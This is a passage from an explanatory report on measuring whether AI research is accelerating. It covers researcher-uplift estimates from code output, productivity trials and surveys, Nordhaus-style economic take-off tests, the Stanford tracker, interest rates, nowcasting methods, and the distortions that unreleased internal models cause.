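| Computing share of research spending | Lagging | Training runs grew, or chip prices rose |
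| Computing power needed for a fixed score | Lagging | Training data improved |

The order changes if the reference series is the pace of progress instead of automation. If new research takes six months to reach a finished model, a change in how researchers spend their time would lead progress by about six months.

Capability evaluations give the earliest evidence of automation. Existing tests cover software engineering, the reproduction of published papers and machine-learning competitions. They cover the choice of which ideas to pursue much less well, but Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment on this skill. In it, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is, because real projects have vaguer goals and slower feedback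 than tests.

Time records show more directly how researchers work. Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors researchers' screens and sorts their activities into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI and checking its output. A company would then report the average share of time spent on each. A large shift from doing research to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and many employees would dislike it.

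The capital share is the easiest of these measures to calculate, but it is also easy to misread. It is the cost of computing power for research and development (R&D) divided by total R&D spending. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on computing has a capital share of 75%. If it halves its staff costs and spends an extra $0.5 billion on running AI agents, the share rises to 87.5%. If it keeps all its staff and doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86%. Only the first change is automation, but the two look almost the same in the accounts. Records of how much computing power the company uses for training and how much for inference (running a finished model) would distinguish them, because the AI agents would add to inference and the larger model would add to training.

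Experiments are the most direct way to test how much AI helps with research. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. If AI alone did best, companies would have good reason to remove people from that kind of work, while better results from mixed teams would mean that people still contributed something. Such experiments are expensive because they take up skilled researchers' time, and their results are hard to compare between years because the participants change.

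### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day into the shared codebase as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this implied for researcher uplift. The answer depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work.

Suppose that coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, and that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects, as in Amdahl's law, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that either researchers can substitute code for other work, perhaps by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the new code is of little value.

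Kwa's calculations start from the first possibility. The simplest one uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for output that depends on two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where *Y* is research output, *C* the amount of code, *N* the amount of other work and β the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code grows by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, research output grows by M^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 1/2, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

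The result is sensitive to β, which Kwa set at one half after asking people what seemed reasonable. If researchers used to spend only a third of their time on coding, the same formula gives an uplift of exactly 2.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula in which the degree can vary. With β at one half, it gives

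U = (½ g^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here *U* is the uplift, *g* is how many times faster an hour of coding has become, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is high if code can easily replace other work and zero if it cannot replace it at all. (Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1.) Suppose σ is 2. The first line becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second M = g²/U. Setting *M* to 8 gives a *g* of about 4.8 and an uplift of about 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are surprisingly similar:

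| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will cut back on coding, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, but only because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where the formula is least sensitive to the elasticity σ. If code output had grown thirtyfold, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.5 to 8.5.

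The table also shows how one indicator can help to interpret another. Anthropic could estimate which row applies by measuring how much time its researchers now spend on coding. Kwa considers the top row implausible because it would mean they spend less than two hours of a 40-hour week coding.

AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa assumed that the speed-up for high-stakes code was only the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. But all these figures are based on the assumption that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise to 3.2.

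The most serious objections concern the code itself. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Kwa divided the eightfold increase by 1.8, a rough middle value, to get 4.4, which lowered the uplift to about 2. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and code per person then more than tripled in the following half-year.

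Researchers may also be using AI to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Some researchers may enjoy coding with AI and do more of it than their research requires. This would undermine the whole calculation, because its estimate of the value of code depends on the assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. A reader who finds it implausible that code can replace so much other work could instead conclude that much of the code is not worth writing.

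Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be only 1.6.

None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research overall. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa thinks this is compatible with an uplift above 2, because progress also depends on computing power. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which multiplies the speed-up in labour, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in computing power, raised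 to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 would make overall research 1.77 times faster, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

### Surveys and controlled trials

A simpler method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's staff survey said AI had multiplied their output by four. In METR's survey of a broader group of engineers and researchers, the average answer was about two.

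METR's first trial of AI coding tools showed why developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work need checking. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

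The developers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were equally mistaken, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. That is close to Kwa's estimate, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff.

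A survey can also mislead even when respondents judge their own speed correctly. Suppose AI produces in 15 minutes a chart that would take five hours by hand. The researcher has done the task 20 times faster, but has gained much less than five hours if the chart was never worth that much time. Chan and colleagues point to errors in the opposite direction, since people may come to take AI's help for granted or stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it.

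METR started another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its February 2026 update, *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*, estimated that developers from the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI than without it, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought these figures probably understated the speedup, because many developers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

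This kind of selection can hide a large effect. A developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. If AI cuts five of them to six minutes each and doesn't help with the rest, all ten take 5.5 hours, an uplift of 1.8. But if the developer enters only the tasks AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no effect. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials of this design are likely to fail just when uplift becomes large. METR could still compare an older AI model with a newer one, since nobody would have to give up AI altogether, but that would measure the gain between the two models rather than the total uplift.

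### No past take-offs to learn from

Nobody can repeat what Mitchell and Burns did, because there are no past accelerations of AI research to study. A single acceleration would be a poor basis for choosing indicators. If none of the 14 metrics had any predictive value but each had an even chance of rising beforehand, about seven would still seem to have predicted it.

An index that combined AI indicators using the Conference Board's formula would be easy to calculate but hard to interpret. It can be unclear even whether an indicator should rise or fall as AI research is automated. Chan and colleagues note that human researchers could become more valuable until the last stage of automation, because AI makes each of them more productive. Hiring might therefore rise during most of the process and fall only near the end. The indicators may also miss the most important step. If human judgement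 about research directions is the last bottleneck, automating it could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the share of tasks that AI does.

An indicator may also become less reliable if governments attach rules to it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. British policymakers had hoped to manage the economy through the money supply, but its previously stable links with incomes and interest rates broke down. Builders have no reason to apply for permits just to influence the Leading Economic Index, but an AI company might well adjust a number that could delay its next model. If a law required outside inspection of companies with a capital share above 90%, a company at 91% could move part of its computing bill from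 research to customer service.

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas made the broader criticism that statistical relationships reflect how people behaved under the policies of the time, and people behave differently when policies change. For example, high inflation had often gone together with low unemployment. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to create jobs, workers and firms would come to expect it, and the effect would fade. The Lucas critique applies even when everyone reports honestly. If a rule restricted AI systems that could start experiments without human approval, a company might have a person approve every experiment. The official list of what the systems were allowed to do would stay short, but the approvals could become a formality.

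### Choosing indicators without a track record

Causal reasoning can replace part of the missing history. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose asking experts which milestones lie on the way to some major development in AI, then having them draw a diagram of which milestones make others possible. The milestones to watch are those that make many others possible. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking people only about what they know from their own work, so machine-learning researchers, for example, would describe the limits of their current methods instead of guessing when AI will match humans. The diagram is still a set of opinions, and nobody can test it against past take-offs either.

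Some causal links are more dependable because they rest on physical necessity. A company cannot run a million AI researchers without the chips to run them on. It could disguise what the chips are doing more easily than it could do without them. Such a link is more likely to hold after a change in the rules than a correlation between, say, staff numbers and automation.

It also helps to use several different kinds of measures, as Chan and colleagues recommend. An increase in merged code could mean that AI is writing longer code, and a higher capital share could reflect a larger training run. Neither would explain why researchers were also spending more of their time checking AI's work while internal AI agents used a growing share of the chips. But combining measures offers little protection if they share a weakness, and nearly all of these would come from the companies themselves. Chan and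 colleagues therefore suggest that outside organisations run the surveys and check the figures by a common method. Some indicators could also be left out of the rules, so that companies would have less reason to try to influence them.

Analysts could get some of the practice that economists get from past recessions by studying smaller changes. Whenever a company gives its staff a much better model, they could check whether test scores, time records and chip use change in the expected order. For example, Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, a jump that Kwa links to Mythos Preview. If several companies each introduced a few such models a year, analysts would soon have dozens of cases. They could learn which indicators respond first to better AI tools, though not which ones would precede a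 lasting acceleration.

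## Economy-wide signs of an AI take-off

AI developers control most of the data on their own research, and little of it goes back more than a few years. Government agencies have collected national statistics from thousands of businesses for decades. Several economists have therefore searched these statistics for signs of an AI take-off, meaning a very large and lasting rise in economic growth driven by AI. A take-off differs from an acceleration of AI research and would probably come later.

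### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known tests come from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years.

The tests rest on the idea that machines might replace workers instead of just helping them. Suppose that computers and software keep improving while the number of workers stays the same. In a standard model of production, the division of income between capital (machines, buildings and software) and labour is

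capital income / labour income = A × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *K* is the amount of capital adjusted for quality, *L* the amount of labour, *A* a constant and σ the elasticity of substitution between the two. Suppose capital receives 40% of all income, and *K* then grows tenfold. If σ is 1.25, so that machines can replace workers fairly easily, capital's share rises to 51%. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 27%, because machines become plentiful and the workers needed to run them become scarce.

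Capital's share of income also determines how much output rises when capital grows. With a fixed workforce, output grows at roughly this share multiplied by the growth rate of capital. If capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 4% when the share is 40% and by 8% when it is 80%. The extra output pays for more investment, so capital grows faster too. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, describes a typical simulation with σ at 1.25, in which growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant 10% a year. Nordhaus found that growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%.

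Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data up to about 2015. Two of the tests weakly supported the view that a singularity was coming, because capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and computers, software and other information capital made up a growing part of the capital stock.

Three tests counted against a take-off. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grew by only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. The capital stock had slowly fallen relative to output, whereas the model predicted an accelerating rise. Nordhaus also checked whether official statistics were missing a boom in information technology. If they were, the industries that use the technology should have shown a jump in productivity, and they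 did not. The sixth test, whether σ is above 1, was ambiguous because the estimates were too close to 1.

To estimate the time to a singularity, Nordhaus extended the two supportive trends into the future. Capital's share, rising 0.47 percentage points a year, would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant enough. These estimates assume that neither trend speeds up, so they are of little use for predicting when an acceleration might begin. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests rely on a small amount of fairly short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change.

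### The Stanford tracker

In June 2026 Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab launched a monthly version of this exercise, first called the Takeoff Tracker and later the Transformation Tracker. According to the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the tracker follows 12 US series.

The Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests and dropped the others. Regular estimates of σ and of uncounted productivity growth are hard to obtain, and a take-off could move the ratio of capital to output either way. The ratio might rise at first if companies installed many machines before these raised output much, but it would fall later as each machine produced more. Nordhaus's negative result for this ratio, one of three, is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

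To classify a series, the Lab first fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how large and long-lasting departures from that trend normally are. It then simulates many histories in which the trend stops in 2010 and only ordinary fluctuations continue, allowing for errors in the fitted trend. It compares the average of the latest year of real data with these simulations. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a take-off, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

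The reading of 1 July 2026 was as follows:

| Evidence | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

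The supply-chain measures track the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital, whether at the final producer or at any of its suppliers. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without any paid labour. One measure covers electronics, the other takes the highest share found in any industry, and neither is rising.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a take-off. At the launch in June, it rated seven series neutral, three mild and two strong, and only the real interest rate had changed category by July. The Lab uses several series so that no single one has too much influence. It does not average them into a composite index like the Conference Board's, or set a single trigger like the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when unemployment rises by a fixed amount.

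Six of the 12 series show at least mild evidence of a change. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a one in five chance of reaching that level, so one would expect two or three to do so. If the series were also independent, six or more would reach it only about 2% of the time. But they are not independent, since software, for instance, enters two of them directly.

The assumption that trends stopped in 2010 matters more. A share that stood at 38% in 2010 and has risen by half a percentage point a year both before and since would now be at 46%, and the Lab would compare it with simulated values around 38%. If ordinary fluctuations were only a point or two, this would count as strong evidence even though the trend had not changed. The Lab chose this deliberately, because it regards a persistent trend towards a capital-driven economy as evidence in itself. Both series with strong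 evidence are continuing long upward trends, so neither is a sign of recent acceleration.

### What interest rates might reveal

Most of the tracker's series measure past events, but interest rates also depend on what people expect. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. They defined transformative AI as AI that either greatly speeds up economic growth or, if its goals conflict with human values, might cause human extinction.

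The argument starts from how people divide their spending between the present and the future. Those who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save and may want to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who think they may be dead in 20 years have little reason to save either. A standard formula combines the two effects:

r ≈ ρ + γg + p

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *p* is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, consumption grows by 2% a year and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, but so would growth of 2% with an 8% yearly risk of extinction. We therefore can't tell from a high rate whether investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

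Long-term interest rates can rise before growth does. If everyone were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 10% in 15 years, the 30-year real rate would already be 7%, the average of 15 years at 3% and 15 years at 11%. The effect is much smaller if people are unsure. In the same model, a 50% chance of the boom gives a 30-year rate of about 4.4%, and a 25% chance gives only 3.6%. Savings are worth most to people in the futures without a boom, so those futures largely determine the price of a bond. A small rise in rates could therefore mean that investors see a fairly high chance of a take-off.

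Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the theory, and a later version uses data from different countries to show that higher long-term growth expectations raise long-term real rates.

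Economists have disputed whether AI would raise interest rates. The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth matters because people who expected valuable new products, such as treatments for ageing, might save for them instead of borrowing.

Uncertainty can also push interest rates down. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, and investors who cannot tell which companies will survive may prefer government bonds. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models people in different economic positions. In the model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If this model is right, bond yields could be low even when investors fully expect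 a take-off.

The market's reactions to new AI models can be interpreted in more than one way. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* describes a study of 17 major releases by Andrews and Farboodi, which found that US government bond yields fell around the releases, even after adjusting for inflation. Such a fall is usually taken to mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts. The commentary argues that they may not have, and a release that made the future seem less certain could also have increased demand for safe bonds.

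The rise in the Stanford tracker's interest-rate series is also hard to interpret. The series uses ten-year bonds, so it largely misses a boom that investors expect in 15 years. Rates also respond to government borrowing, central bank policy and investment in AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports a sharp rise in spending on data centres. Companies that borrow to build them can push up rates even if lenders expect no take-off.

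### Why most of these series lag research

An acceleration of AI research would begin in a few companies that employ a tiny part of the workforce. Suppose they have 10,000 researchers in the United States, each contributing 20 times as much to GDP as the average worker. In a workforce of about 160 million, they would account for roughly 0.125% of GDP. Even if AI doubled their output overnight, GDP would rise by only about 0.125%, too little to stand out in the statistics.

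Larger effects can't appear until companies release the resulting models and other businesses learn to use them. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* estimates that in August 2026, 40.5% of US workers used generative AI at work, but it saved only 2.1% of all workers' hours. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would be about 2% higher than without AI. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, this is a little over half a percentage point a year.

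Other influences on productivity can easily be as large. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7%, nearly double the past decade's average. He saw this as a sign that earlier investment in AI was starting to pay off. The estimate followed a revision that cut 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000. But The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* pointed out that tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from low-productivity industries, which raises the average without making anyone more productive. Carollo and colleagues likewise attribute the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. In July, Brynjolfsson's lab still rated labour productivity neutral.

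The lag could last for many years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable. If they are right, AI research could accelerate enormously in that period without growth reaching Nordhaus's 20% threshold.

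Detailed employment data can show the effects of AI sooner than national totals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. This age group made up only 7.4% of the sample at the start, so the decline hardly affects the total. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. Even if AI caused all of it, the figures would measure the use of AI by ordinary businesses, which can keep growing while AI research slows.

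Unlike most economy-wide signs, investment could rise before AI research accelerates, because developers need chips and electricity first. Computing equipment's share of all equipment and the growth of electricity generation could therefore be early signs, but both would also rise if companies only expected more customers. Computing equipment's share has only now returned to its level of the early 2000s, and no take-off followed then.

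Asset prices could give much earlier warning, if traders have good information. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that changing beliefs about AI could push up interest rates well before any breakthrough. But traders cannot react to a speed-up they do not know about, and developers keep much of the evidence secret. Bond prices are therefore more likely to reflect public expectations about AI than current research inside AI laboratories.

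### What national statistics can add

Economic data can show whether faster AI research has begun to matter outside the AI companies. If a capability index accelerated and productivity growth then rose in many industries, first in those that used AI most, that would be good evidence that the index had measured something useful. If productivity stayed flat for years, that would not prove that research had never accelerated, because the new abilities might be too narrow to be of much use, or businesses might be slow to adopt them.

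These data are also much harder for an AI developer to influence than its own reports, because no single company supplies more than a small part of them. They matter to governments whether or not AI research is speeding up, because a state that relies on taxing wages will lose revenue if income shifts from wages to the owners of capital.

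## Nowcasting from late, incomplete and revised data

An AI take-off would show up in national statistics only after it had spread well beyond the AI companies. Evidence from inside those companies comes sooner, but it comes in pieces at different times, and the companies sometimes correct it later. Economists face a milder version of this problem every quarter, because until the first official GDP figure comes out, they have only dozens of monthly statistics, each covering part of the economy.

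### Updating an estimate as data arrive

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, set out a formal method for combining these statistics, which they applied to about 200 American series. It relies on the fact that most economic statistics rise and fall together, so that a few hidden factors can account for much of their movement. With a single factor *f*, the general strength of the economy, the model is

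x_i,t = λ_i f_t + e_i,t

f_t = a f_(t−1) + u_t

Here x_i,t is the value of indicator *i* in month *t*, λ_i is how strongly that indicator responds to the economy, and e_i,t is everything else that affects it, including measurement error. The second equation links one month to the next. The number *a* is close to 1 if booms and slumps tend to last, and u_t is the new disturbance in month *t*. Statisticians call this a state-space model because it separates a hidden state from imperfect readings of it.

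Once economists have estimated these numbers from past data, they can use whatever readings are available. In mid-March, these might be a survey of manufacturers for March, employment for February and foreign trade for January. Giannone and colleagues call this uneven end of the data a "jagged edge". A simpler method would ignore the newest figures until the others for the same month were published.

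Each new figure changes the estimate through a rule called the Kalman filter. If the current estimate is *m* with standard deviation *s*, and a new reading *y* has an error with standard deviation *r*, then

k = s² / (s² + r²)

new estimate = m + k (y − m)

new variance = (1 − k) s²

The weight *k* lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the reading is precise or the old estimate was vague.

The same arithmetic would work for AI. Suppose an analyst thinks the acceleration factor is probably about 1.0, meaning no change in pace, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A benchmark trend then gives a reading of 1.8, with an error of 0.6. The weight on this reading is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.36), or 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way toward it, to 1.16. A second reading of 1.5, with an error of 0.4, gets a weight of 0.31. The final estimate is about 1.27, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

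That estimate is well below both readings because the analyst was fairly confident at the start that nothing had changed. Someone who started at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1 would end up at 1.53. Estimates also become less certain as they age. If the true factor typically drifts by 0.1 a month in either direction, the standard deviation of 0.22 grows to 0.28 after three months without new data.

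A nowcast moves only when a reading differs from what the model predicted, so a good jobs report can lower it if the model predicted an even better one. How far the nowcast moves also depends on when the reading arrives. An earlier version of the work, Giannone and colleagues' *Nowcasting GDP and Inflation* (2005), separated the effect of a statistic's early release from the effect of its content. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia changed the nowcast more than the government's employment report did, but official data like the employment report mattered much more once the survey's earlier release was taken into account. By the same logic, rough internal test scores that arrive in June could be more useful to someone watching AI than a careful study that arrives in November.

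The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a weekly GDP nowcast based on a model of this kind. The Atlanta Fed's version, GDPNow, follows the method of the official accounts more closely, by predicting 13 components of GDP and adding them up. GDPNow's final estimates have missed the first official figure by about 0.8 percentage points on average since 2011, a large error when growth is typically 2% or 3%.

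In early 2025 a single series, gold imports, caused a much larger error. Businesses rushed gold into the United States in case of new tariffs. The trade statistics count this gold as imports, but GDP mostly leaves it out, because gold in a vault is neither consumed nor used in production. GDPNow subtracted it like any other import, and its final estimate was a fall in GDP at an annual rate of 2.7%. A version corrected for gold gave a fall of 1.5%, while the New York Fed's nowcast showed growth of more than 2%. The first official figure was a fall of 0.3%.

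The update rule also understates uncertainty when errors are correlated. Both readings in the AI example might come from the same company's models, tested on overlapping benchmarks. If those benchmarks exaggerate progress, both readings will be too high, and the second will seem to confirm the first. With ten readings that each have an error of 0.4, the rule gives a combined error of about 0.13, leaving aside the starting estimate. If half the variance of each error comes from a shared source, the true figure is 0.30. If all of it does, the combined error is still 0.4, the same as for a single reading. Economists can estimate how much error their readings share from decades of data, but analysts of AI mostly have to guess.

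### Cases that nobody has reported yet

Epidemiologists also nowcast, but they start from counts that will rise as late reports arrive. Someone who falls ill on Monday may see a doctor on Wednesday, and the test result may reach the health agency the following week. The latest counts are therefore always too low, and a growing outbreak can look as if it is fading.

Health agencies correct for this with a reporting triangle, a table that sorts cases by when people fell ill and how long the reports took to arrive. (Insurers use a similar table for claims.) Here is an invented one at the end of the third week:

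| Fell ill in | Reported the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far | Estimated true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Week 2 | 27 | 13 | not yet known | 40 | 44 |
| Week 3 | 30 | not yet known | not yet known | 30 | 50 |

The agency knows from earlier outbreaks that 60% of reports normally arrive in the same week, 30% a week later and 10% the week after that. The 30 cases reported so far for week 3 should therefore be 60% of the true number, which gives 30/0.6 = 50. The outbreak appears to be waning in the raw totals of 40, 40 and 30, but in the corrected totals it is growing by more than 10% a week.

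The correction is less reliable when few reports have arrived. If each case independently has a 60% chance of having been reported already, the estimate of 50 has a standard deviation of about 6. Five reports at a point when only 10% have normally arrived would also give an estimate of 50, but with a standard deviation of about 21.

A change in the delay causes a more serious error. Suppose new equipment lets the laboratory report 75% of cases in the same week. Thirty reports would then mean only 40 cases and no growth, but an agency that still divided by 0.6 would estimate 50. If the laboratory were instead overloaded and reported only 40% in the same week, 30 reports would mean 75 cases, and the agency's estimate of 50 would miss most of the growth. The second mistake is especially likely in a bad outbreak, because laboratories fall behind then.

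The agency can re-estimate the delay from recent weeks, but the late reports for those weeks have not come in yet. A rise in same-week reports could mean more illness or faster reporting, and the agency can't tell which until the late reports arrive.

### Models that appear late or never

An AI model that a company uses but has not released resembles an infection that has occurred but has not been counted. The AI sources here do not draw this analogy, but their dates show a real gap. In a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dated its observations to 23 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later.

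Some models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered an internal model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic used it heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, but had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

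How far ahead Model 2 was depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored only 1.5 points above the released Mythos 5 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index, a lead of about a month of progress. The gap was wider on CoBench, a test built from technical problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, while Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. An outsider who knew only the released models would therefore have been about a month behind on general capability, but might have underestimated AI's usefulness for research by much more.

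A constant delay doesn't distort the pace of progress. If every model came out three months after a company's staff began using it, the whole curve would move three months to the right and keep its slope. A changing delay does distort it. If the true pace is *v* and the delay grows by *d*′ months each month, a trend based on release dates has the slope

v / (1 + d′)

Suppose a company's best internal model gains 15 index points in a year. If the release delay grows from one month to five during that year, the models from the start and end of the year come out 16 months apart, and the apparent pace is about 11 points a year. If the delay shrinks from five months to one, they come out eight months apart, and the apparent pace is 22.5 points a year, 50% above the true pace, only because the company started releasing its models sooner.

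METR avoided this problem in its assessment of Anthropic by using internal dates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that one of the most useful dates was the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, because this puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz argues that with public models alone, one could still describe Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, as a jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer internal models make that description hard to defend. Including them raised the estimated ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

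Internal models can also create a false acceleration if analysts add them only for recent months. If a company's best internal model is always three points ahead of its best public one, a series that starts the year with a public model and ends it with an internal one will show a gain of 18 points when the true gain was 15. The pace will then seem to have risen by a fifth. To avoid this, analysts need data on internal models for the earlier period too.

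The company also has some control over the internal date. Anthropic now reviews models before widespread internal use, and Mowshowitz reports that it first deployed Model 2 only in places with better controls. A longer review would delay most staff's access to the model, even if the research behind it had gone just as fast.

The reporting triangle can't correct for AI models that haven't been released. Dividing 30 reported cases by 60% works because the unreported cases have usually been delayed for reasons unrelated to how fast the disease is spreading. AI developers choose when to release a model, partly based on what it can do. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might have kept Model 2 to itself because it was specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to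 release, or likely to help competitors move faster. If developers withhold models because of danger or competition, the most capable models are the most likely to be missing from the data.

The triangle also estimates the total number of models trained, while the pace of frontier progress depends on the best model. If a company normally releases 60% of its models within three months and has released three from the latest batch, it has probably trained about five. The estimate would be the same whether the other two were failed experiments or far better than anything on sale.

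Adding a typical lead to the public trend would not solve this either, because an outsider would need to know the current pace of progress to estimate the gap in capability. A six-month lead equals 7.5 points if progress runs at 15 points a year, but 15 points if it runs at 30, so faster progress widens the gap even when the delay is constant. Brinsa similarly notes that a developer's lead over the people assessing its risks could grow as the time between generations of models shrinks. Publishing scores on a fixed schedule, as Cotra suggested, would help because the company would no longer choose the delay.

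### Keeping the old figures

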